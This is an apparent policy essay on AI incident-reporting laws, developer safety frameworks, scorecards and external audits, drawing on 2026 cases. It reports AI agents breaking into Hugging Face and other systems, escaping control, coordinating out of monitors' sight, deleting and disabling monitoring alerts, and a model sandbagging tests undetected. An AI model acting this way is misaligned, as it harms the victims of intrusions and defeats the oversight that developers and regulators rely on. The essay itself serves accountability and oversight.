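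4. a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, so the clause on weights does not cover them. Even if a criminal gang copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would have nothing to report under this clause until somebody got hurt. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same term slightly more widely, to include damage to or loss of property. The legislature could add that wording to this clause.

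The clause on loss of control does not cover the July incident, for the same reason. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the law also requires a death or an injury.

The Hugging Face attack seems to be the kind of event that the clause on catastrophic risk covers, because the law's list of routes to catastrophe includes autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. But the risk must also meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Damage to data counts, because the law's definition of property includes intangible property, but a fall in the victim's share price doesn't. California's Attorney General could try arguing that any harm is enough once such a risk has begun to materialise. I don't expect a court to agree, because a risk of 50 deaths hasn't materialised if nobody has died.

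The remaining clause, on deception, requires no injury. It could apply to the Hugging Face attack, depending on facts that a developer is best placed to know. It applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI, and exploiting a hole in a sealed environment is more like picking a lock than lying. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the agents worked together through message boards without human involvement. The clause fits much better if they did so to hide their plans from OpenAI's monitors than if the monitors just weren't checking the boards.

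The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, since a test of whether a model can hack isn't designed to make the model deceive the people running it. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no baseline for measuring an increase, although agents that break into a real company on their own seem like decent evidence of one.

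Anthropic's case is weaker because, if a misconfigured test left the models a route to real companies, they may not have had to subvert any of Anthropic's controls to reach them. The agents on the German wiki come closer, because some of them tried to get round their restrictions, but trying openly wouldn't be deception. Whether the Medicare and Google cases qualify depends on how the agents behaved towards their developers.

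The developer is the first to apply the deception clause, and this is the clause's worst feature. If the developer's lawyers conclude that a break-in involved no deception, it files nothing, and no official sees their reasoning. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, so their shorter deadlines won't apply to an incident that falls outside it.

A better rule would count any case in which a frontier model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU's approach could keep agencies from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer may group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The wiki's 14,666 edits could then go in one report.

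### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. If lives were in imminent danger, it would have to alert a suitable authority by 21 July. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so it would have to report there by 23 July. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so that report would be due by 25 July. California allows 15 days, which would make the deadline 4 August.

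California's longer deadline is harder to defend because the report requires so little. The state's form covers only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete it in an afternoon. The EU requires far more in an initial report, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, evidence of the model's role, and the developer's response, yet its deadlines for most serious harms are shorter. It keeps this manageable by requiring only what the developer knows at the time.

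The EU also requires the developer to follow up. According to act legal, the developer must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, with an analysis of the root cause and any related near misses. In the American states, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to, even if its first report turned out to be wrong.

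The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. California's deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, which could mean noticing a break-in or determining that it meets the legal definition. A slow legal review could separate the two by weeks. The New York State Senate's text starts the 72 hours from either a formal determination or facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but doesn't specify that the earlier one governs. The Illinois General Assembly kept only the reasonable belief, which is the best of the three versions because a company can't extend its deadline by delaying a formal determination.

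ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code's period for reporting harm to people, property or the environment starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. This is fair to a company whose agents acted without its knowledge. The attack on Hugging Face was public from 16 July, for example, but OpenAI could hardly have reported its own involvement before it knew of it.

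But all of these deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has longer to report them. In the Medicare case, leaving aside whether the access met the definition, a report on 10 September would have been on time under California's rule if the developer had discovered the incident on or after 26 August, when the access was already 69 days old. Under a 72-hour rule, a report on the same day would still have been on time if the developer had discovered the incident on or after 7 September.

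A deadline for reporting therefore needs a companion duty to monitor what models do, especially while they are in training or under test.

### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI asked for such a duty on 21 August, in a LinkedIn post by its global affairs team. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the main passage. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

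This was a big change for a company that had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It came a month after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI needed to repair its reputation. OpenAI had also already begun using safeguards that, by its own account, caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a new legal duty would make its rivals adopt them too.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, because start-ups would struggle to afford the staff and technology. His firm might well sell more under such a law, which makes his criticism more credible. He also accepted that the protections may be necessary. The barrier should be small if California applies the duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with most of SB 53. A smaller company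 that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must already have substantial funding, and its agents could break into a hospital's systems just as easily.

The bigger problem is that the request, as reported, concerned monitoring and security. If California adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, developers would have to look for break-ins but would not have to report most of what they found. The legislature should also make the conduct that OpenAI described reportable, even when it causes no injury.

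It should also drop the reference to confidential information. Agents that take over a public wiki compromise nothing confidential, and agents that shut down a website might not either. The warning sign is that a model entered a system without authorisation, and whether it finds anything confidential there is partly luck.

### Whom the developer must tell

None of the state laws requires the developer to tell the victim. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's system, the developer could meet every reporting deadline without telling the hospital. Other laws may fill part of the gap, particularly where personal data is involved, but those duties often fall on the organisation that holds the data, which can't meet them until it learns of the break-in.

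In Australia, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal information it holds generally has 30 days to assess it, and must notify the people affected if serious harm is likely. The government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. Whether or not the agent saw anyone's records, officials lost nearly three months in which they could have checked the logs, fixed the security flaw and warned patients if necessary.

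The American reporting rules would have done little to inform Australia even if the incident had met their definition. California's Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. Illinois has a similar list. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include the Australian government, but it doesn't have to.

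The parliamentary hearing in Sydney took place on 6 October, 26 days after the government was told. A legislature can use a hearing to obtain dates that a company has left out. In the Medicare case, the most important date is when the developer first had enough evidence to suspect its own agent. If that was in early September, the failure was mainly in monitoring. If it was in June, the company withheld the information, and Australia would have good reason to impose its own reporting deadline.

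State agencies could also miss incidents that developers report only to a federal agency. California and Illinois can accept compliance with a comparable federal rule, even one that doesn't require a report to the state. New York would still require a copy at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it comes with independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Both conditions are worth adopting elsewhere, since a state that gives up its own deadline should at least get the report and some assurance that it is complete.

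### The EU's first cases

The European Commission has had the most practice with incident reporting. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public. Officials expected more information and hadn't decided whether to follow up formally. By 1 September, the Commission had used its new powers to send formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

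The EU's AI Act is not entirely clear about what a company must report. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A cybersecurity breach that does no lasting damage doesn't obviously fit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is clearer, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but signing it is voluntary.

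In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after a service that distributes software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported, so OpenAI may have broken the rule or may have read it differently from its critics.

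By 14 October, Euronews was treating the incidents as the first real test of the Commission's powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If so, the Commission should publish guidance on whether unauthorised access is enough to require a report before another developer has to guess.

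A private phone call to officials in Brussels is better than silence, but it shouldn't replace a formal report. A formal report is dated, must include specific information, and leaves a record, so the company can't later change its account of what it said.

### How soon to publish

The best argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. On 20 July OpenAI thought its agents were probably responsible. The full reports, including those by outside investigators, came out on 26 August. If OpenAI had published a confident explanation on the first day, it might have spent the next five weeks making corrections, and people tend to remember the first version.

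But a company can announce an incident before explaining it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI had identified the attackers. Other companies could then check their systems, and developers could check whether their agents were involved. OpenAI identified the attackers four days after the disclosure, though the dates don't prove that the announcement helped.

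Security rarely justifies hiding that a break-in happened. As with software flaws, it can justify withholding how the agents got in until the victim has fixed the weakness, and sometimes for longer if other companies share it.

The victim needs to know immediately, but it may want time to secure its systems and warn its own customers before the incident becomes public. It may also prefer never to be named. The developer should usually respect that preference if the victim is a small company with no wider duty to the public. A government health service is different because the people whose records it holds have their own claim to know. A developer that cites the victim's privacy should have to show that the victim asked for privacy, because the developer also benefits from silence.

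Fear of liability discourages reporting, because engineers who expect every report to become evidence against their employer will write as little as they can. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* tries to reduce this fear by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This can't stop a victim from suing or a newspaper from drawing its own conclusions, but it lets a regulator count prompt reporting in the company's favour.

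The American states favour secrecy far too much. California must produce its first summary of incidents from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The summaries will contain only anonymised, combined information, and the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to California in July, the state would not have had to tell the public anything for at least five months, and might then have published only a number in a table.

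A more sensible rule would require the developer to tell the victim as soon as it suspects its model was involved, and the regulator within 72 hours. Within 30 days of discovering the incident, the developer would publish a short notice giving the type of system affected, any known harm, and the dates of the incident, its discovery and each notification. The regulator could extend the 30 days if the vulnerability were still unfixed, but would have to set a new deadline. The developer could publish a fuller account after the investigation.

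Those dates are harmless to publish, and without them outsiders can't check whether a developer met its deadline. The Act requires developers to report "without undue delay". When the Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, its spokesperson declined to say when the report had arrived, so only OpenAI and the Commission know whether OpenAI met that requirement.

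## Checking a safety claim against the developer's own documents

A developer's safety promises are easier to check than its incident reports, because the promises and much of the evidence are on its own website. Small watchdog groups have done most of this checking so far. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded, looks for places where AI companies break their commitments. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs, tracks the leading developers' safety practices. Neither has any right to see private documents, so they rely on close reading. Anyone can do the same:

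1. Save a dated copy of the framework in force when the developer released the model. If the company has several such documents, find out which one the law binds it to follow.
2. Copy out every promise of the form "if X, then we will Y", word for word, including those in tables and appendices.
3. Look in the model's system card for evidence that X happened and that the developer did Y.
4. Note anything missing, and any condition that appears in the card but not in the framework.
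5. Put specific questions to the company and give it a reasonable time to answer.
6. Publish both texts with the company's reply, and correct mistakes openly.

Readers can also check a safety claim against promises the developer made outside its framework. In its blog post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release.

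In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California's new law, when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute shows how much a critic can prove by reading the developer's own documents.

### The promises behind a "High" rating

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) treats the model as "High" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so at launch. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model was the first to pass the warning thresholds on all three of the company's tests. In simulated network break-ins, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI concluded that it could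 not rule out High capability, so it chose the cautious rating.

That rating triggered four commitments in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of 15 April.

| Commitment for a High cybersecurity model | Evidence in the system card | Did OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls at OpenAI's High standard | A general description, which refers to the weights of an older product, ChatGPT agent | A reader can't tell |
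| High-standard safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account bans and identity checks; testers found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request | The safeguards exist, but whether they are enough is a matter of judgement |
| High-standard safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that checks the model's actions only afterwards | Disputed |
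| Contributions to cyberdefence policies and tools | A free security tool for some open-source projects, among other measures | Yes, though almost anything would count |

The safeguards in the disputed row are meant to stop a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) from escaping human control while OpenAI's staff are using it. OpenAI didn't claim to have these safeguards, and it conceded that its monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the requirements of a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

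OpenAI argued that it didn't need these safeguards. In a note in the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the missing safeguards as ones that OpenAI should have had before deployment. But the commitment's text concerns internal use, so the important date, which the card doesn't give, is when staff began using the model on a large scale.

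### Whether the wording was ambiguous

OpenAI's framework lists risks and safeguards in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the risk column, which describes an autonomous model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring and so undermine the company's control over every other risk.

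OpenAI's reading has some logic. If the safeguard is meant to deal with a risk that arises only in autonomous models, a model without autonomy doesn't need it. But a company can sensibly promise to take a precaution before the danger arrives, and readers will naturally look for OpenAI's commitments in the column that lists what it will do.

A separate table, on risks that OpenAI understands less well, also seems to help the company. As a potential response to long-range autonomy, it lists a misalignment report for any model rated High in one of the main categories. If a High cyber rating were already enough to require misalignment safeguards, this would be redundant for cyber, but it would still extend the requirement to models rated High for biology or self-improvement, for which the main table requires no such safeguards.

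Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Calvin and Johnston aren't neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both during its litigation with Elon Musk.

Stein-Perlman is a better source because he read the framework when it came out, ten months before the dispute over this model. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but that the role of autonomy was unclear. He also described OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety, so his uncertainty is decent evidence that the company didn't invent the ambiguity later.

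The plain text still supports the Midas Project's reading. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety promise should follow the stricter reading until it changes the text. OpenAI instead announced the looser reading in the document it used to launch the model.

### The evidence about autonomy

The argument over wording matters less than it appears to. According to Stein-Perlman's post, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. Both readings therefore raise the question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a serious threat, such as a cyberattack. The readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model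 lacked this ability, while on OpenAI's own reading, it had to act only if the model had it.

A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI said in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy. The only proxy it named was Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the benchmark's second version, up from 64% for its predecessor. Since OpenAI didn't specify a score that would indicate autonomy, outsiders can't tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

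Other results in the card are mixed. US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one simulated attack, it set off too many alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alerts, and then completed its mission. OpenAI took the simulations as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. When the model stopped early in Irregular's other tests, it had often given up or asked for hints against instructions.

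OpenAI also treated doubt inconsistently. It rated the model High in hacking because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy when it couldn't measure autonomy properly. Mowshowitz argues that the cautious rule should apply to both, which would have required the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project told Nolan that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The treatment of autonomy is the weakest part of OpenAI's case, because it depends on the company's evidence and not on the meaning of a table.

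The documents show that OpenAI chose the High rating, that the safeguards column contained no autonomy condition, and that the internal monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need. Readers can't tell from them how many employees used the model, what the framework's drafters meant, or how the Safety Advisory Group reached its judgement. A court could order OpenAI to hand over drafts, usage logs and minutes that would answer those questions.

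The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office would have given the same reply whether it had opened a case or had no interest in one, so neither side can use the reply as evidence.

Nolan's outlet, Fortune, also updated the story on the day it appeared, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim and moving the company's denial higher up. A watchdog can avoid a similar update by putting the developer's reply near the top of its own report.

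Mowshowitz concedes that the law punishes OpenAI for having made a good commitment and for admitting that it hadn't met it.

### Later allegations and the state's lawsuit

By mid-November 2026, California had announced no finding on the February complaint. The Midas Project had meanwhile made another complaint about a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May as SB 53 requires. In the framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers and no sections on the four categories.

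OpenAI again replied that it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as risk from being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which fairly describes what had just happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

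This complaint is easier to check than February's because anyone can search a system card for a tier. If the tier is missing, OpenAI may still have assigned one privately. A critic should ask whether the company assigned the tiers before each release, what they were, and why it left them out of the system cards.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender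 of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders. No court has ruled on the claims.

The suit therefore doesn't vindicate the Midas Project's reading of the framework, but it does show that the state can learn things a watchdog can't. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times. The office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, whereas a watchdog can only ask for information.

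OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same report says OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That ability is very close to the danger in the framework's risk column. The disclosure makes OpenAI's relaxed approach in February look worse, but it isn't evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because newer models may have been responsible.

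Two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In February, its monitoring covered internal use of its coding agent through standard set-ups. A critic would naturally ask whether the newer monitors can stop an action or only report it afterwards. OpenAI was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

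### Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and broke it almost at once by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1, The Information reported from company documents. AI Lab Watch had spotted the problem. xAI had set a limit for deployment on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure: the model had to be dishonest less than half the time. In the model card, xAI reported a rate above that limit.

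A numerical promise is much easier for a critic to check, because there is no argument over what the words meant. xAI could reasonably argue that a coding model will seldom face the kind of question used in MASK, but then it should have written an exception for coding models into the policy before releasing one. Stein-Perlman also complained to The Information that xAI was trying to break the policy "quietly". That is harder to show, because xAI published the number that revealed the breach in its own model card.

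Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and let free users try it within days. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. In 2023 Google had joined the White House commitments, under which companies agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases. In early April, Google told TechCrunch that the model was still "experimental", that the company had already done safety testing, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

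Critics could show from two dates that Google had delayed its safety report, but not that it had skipped any tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, and the company replied that it was honouring them. Google's defence depends on having labelled the model "experimental", which is a poor reason to delay a safety report. A model that millions of people can use poses the same risks whatever its label, and users arguably need the warnings more if it is experimental.

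### What scorecards measure

Comparing one promise with one card takes hours, so some groups grade many companies at once. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. In the original edition, 32 indicators covered how a model is made, 33 the model itself and 35 its use. A developer gets one point for each piece of information it discloses adequately.

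| Edition | Developers | Mean score out of 100 | Main change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports, which could include new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring; several new companies |

The index's average scores rose sharply and then collapsed, partly because transparency itself changed. In 2024, developers disclosed, on average, previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators after the researchers asked for it. That accounts for most of the 21-point rise, so the higher score partly reflects a better way of collecting information. The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers changed both the questions and the companies. A reader can tell whether a particular company has become more secretive by comparing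 its answers to questions that stayed the same.

One company can also distort the average. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36.

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade AI companies' safety in its AI Safety Index. Its staff gather public evidence and send the companies a survey. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-minus. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's.

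Google DeepMind objected to the index's previous edition in July 2025, when a spokesperson told the Guardian that it didn't take account of all the company's safety work. The complaint is fair, since graders can't credit safeguards they don't know about, and a company that ignores the survey may get a worse grade than its practices deserve. The obvious remedy is for the company to let someone independent examine that work.

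The choice of graders also affects the grades. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and some of its graders have long warned about extinction from AI. They may well be right, but a panel more worried about bias or fraud would probably weigh the evidence differently. The letter grades don't show how much the graders disagreed. A reader will learn more from the graders' written comments and the evidence behind each grade.

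The two indexes can rate the same companies quite differently. OpenAI and DeepSeek had similar transparency scores in December 2025 (35 and 32), but the safety graders gave OpenAI a C+ and DeepSeek a D. IBM's transparency score of 95 shows that it told the public a great deal about its model, but very little about whether its safeguards would hold if it built something as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

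Extensive disclosure can also reveal that a company is doing badly. If OpenAI had left its note on autonomy out of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it would have been less transparent but just as safe, and the Midas Project would have had a harder time making its case. A good scorecard should score transparency and safety separately, with credit for the admission under transparency and a lower mark for the missing safeguard under safety.

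## Testing claims through outside evaluators and auditors

The Midas Project could not tell from everything OpenAI had published about GPT-5.3-Codex whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had the model, the raw results and the meeting minutes. Outside evaluators, who test a model or examine its developer's practices without working for the developer, can sometimes see such material.

"External experts tested the model" can mean that they spent an afternoon using a chatbot or that they spent months inside the company with access to its logs. Before relying on this claim, a reader needs to know what the experts could see and whether they were free to report it.

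### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for deeper access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and train the model further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

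Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for helping to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. An evaluator checking this claim with only the public product would mostly be testing the safeguards. If she got past them, she would have found a real flaw, but if the model refused, she would learn very little about its underlying knowledge.

Developers can give an outside evaluator deeper query access by turning the filters off and providing a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The evaluator can still only query the model, but this access lets her measure what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave at least one outside tester of GPT-5 this kind of access. The longest continuous period any tester got before release was between two and three weeks.

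Evaluators can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by questioning it, but they can't prove that it lacks one, however many questions they ask. Casper and colleagues point out that safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and that a little further training on harmful examples can bring it back. An evaluator who can train the model can therefore check whether a low score means that the ability is missing or only hidden. This check matters more now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform in tests without being detected, at least when testers tell it to.

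Looking inside a model can also support broader conclusions than testing its answers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. She can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but she can't try every question. If a program can't distinguish the two groups from the model's internal activity, that is better evidence that the model won't treat them differently. Casper and colleagues concede that these tools are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

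An evaluator can learn how the company behaved only from its staff and records. From them, the evaluator might learn that the company cut the biology tests short, that the launch committee never saw the worst result, or that a more capable model is already running inside the company.

Black-box testing is also valuable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, because it carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. Someone who studies the weights in a sealed room may never see the filters that customers encounter, which is a reason to do both. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but Astra's ability to underperform supports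 its argument.

Under more recent proposals, evaluators would examine the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, warns against "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. Six months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Testing models only before their release would have missed this prototype.

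The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
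| 2 | Months | Sample logs, decision records, some training data, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | All models, all relevant staff and records | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks on the hardware itself; surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

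The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. It considers level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. So the audits available now can catch carelessness but would probably not catch a company determined to deceive its auditor. An honest level 1 report would make only a limited claim, for example that three weeks of testing had found no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

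### Four tests of independence

Even an evaluator with full access is of little use to the public if the company can suppress her report. Readers should ask who chose her, who pays her, who controls what she publishes, and what happens if she finds something bad.

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor who wants her contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result.

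The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about CB-2. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to stop letting developers pick and pay their own auditors.

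None of the arrangements for frontier AI passes all four tests.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testers | Developer | Often the developer; METR takes no fee | Depends on a contract that is usually private | Nothing automatic |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer must publish a summary and a redacted report | Attorney General can sue over a breach of the act |
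| California's verifiers and auditor registry | Developer, if it wants a review | Presumably the developer | Unclear | Nothing automatic, because reviews are voluntary |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Apparently METR | METR, subject to narrow redactions | METR can publish; Anthropic needn't act |
| Faculty inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Faculty has narrower rights than METR | Nothing automatic |
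| OpenAI's promised embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Binghamton University's centre | State and university | Donors and the state | Presumably the university | The centre can advise the state but can't punish anyone |

Testing before release is the oldest of these arrangements and still the most common. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims and to protect against blind spots. Assessments can do this, but the developer usually negotiates each contract privately, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that system cards sometimes don't name the evaluators. Developers also don't have to delay a launch because a tester has concerns.

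### What the states have passed

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028, so there is no audit to judge yet.

Developers can no longer skip the audit or withhold all of its results, which is a big improvement. But they still choose and pay the auditor. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote itself, so readers need to read the audit report alongside the framework, because a perfect score means little if the promises are vague.

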